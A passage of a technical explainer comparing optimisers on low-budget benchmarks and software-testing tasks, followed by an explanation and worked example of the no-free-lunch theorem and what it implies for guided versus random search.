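*Optimizing with Low Budgets* (Raponi, Rakotonirina and colleagues, 2023) compared optimisers on 24 mathematical functions and on small neural networks that control simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole. On the functions, Cobyla, an older method that fits a linear surrogate to a few nearby points, won with ten tests per input, and CMA-ES won with 100.

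On the smaller networks, a Gaussian-process method did best with 25 tests. Particle swarms and the Parzen estimator were also among the strongest, although most margins were tiny. With larger networks and budgets, CMA-ES and differential evolution became more competitive. The Parzen estimator's good results are surprising, since it is supposed to be strong on categories and network weights are ordinary numbers. Its settings may partly explain the results. Watanabe found that a common older setting, which gives no weight to untried categories beyond the prior, was almost never among the best 5%.

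Raponi and colleagues also timed how long optimisers took to choose each test. On functions with ten inputs, AX, a Gaussian-process tool, took about eight seconds, and the Parzen estimator took about a twentieth of a second.

An older experiment is closer to software testing. In *Broadening the Search in Search-Based Software Testing*, Feldt and Poulding tuned test-data generators to produce data of a chosen length. After 2,000 evaluations, the average error was 44% for differential evolution and 47% for random search. It was 30% for a combination that used 90% of its budget on an evolutionary method and the rest on refining the best result with Cobyla.

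Language models may change these rankings, though perhaps only slightly for tuning. *Better Together, in the Right Order* (2026) compared EZR with SNAP, an optimiser that uses a language model, on 105 MOOT tasks. SNAP reached the top statistical group only a few percentage points more often than EZR, which ran about 1,000 times faster.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Ganguly and Menzies write that the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that no optimiser wins everywhere. David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorem in 1997. It assumes a finite set of inputs, a finite set of possible scores and search methods that never run the same input twice. Consider every possible function that assigns a score to each input, and give all these functions equal weight. Then for any two search methods A and B, and any number of tests m,

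Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, A) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, B),

where y₁ to yₘ are the scores in the order the search observes them, and both sums run over all functions f. Averaged over all functions, every method therefore has the same chance of finding a failure within m tests.

For example, three inputs that can each pass or fail give eight possible functions. If the first input fails, four functions remain, and the second and third inputs each fail in two of them. The first result therefore doesn't help in choosing which input to test next. The same is true with more inputs and more possible scores.

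In most of these functions, similar inputs have unrelated scores. Real systems are rarely like that. For example, moving a pedestrian ten centimetres usually changes the gap only slightly. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that guided search beats random search on a driving simulator, and that some methods are better than others in practice. Even a single winner on all 106 tuning tasks would be consistent with the theorem. The lack of such a winner and the many ties are experimental results.

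The theorem implies that a method can beat random search only if its assumptions suit the problem. A search that follows a shrinking gap assumes that similar inputs give similar gaps. That assumption did not help on the gearbox requirements with flat scores, where random search sometimes won.
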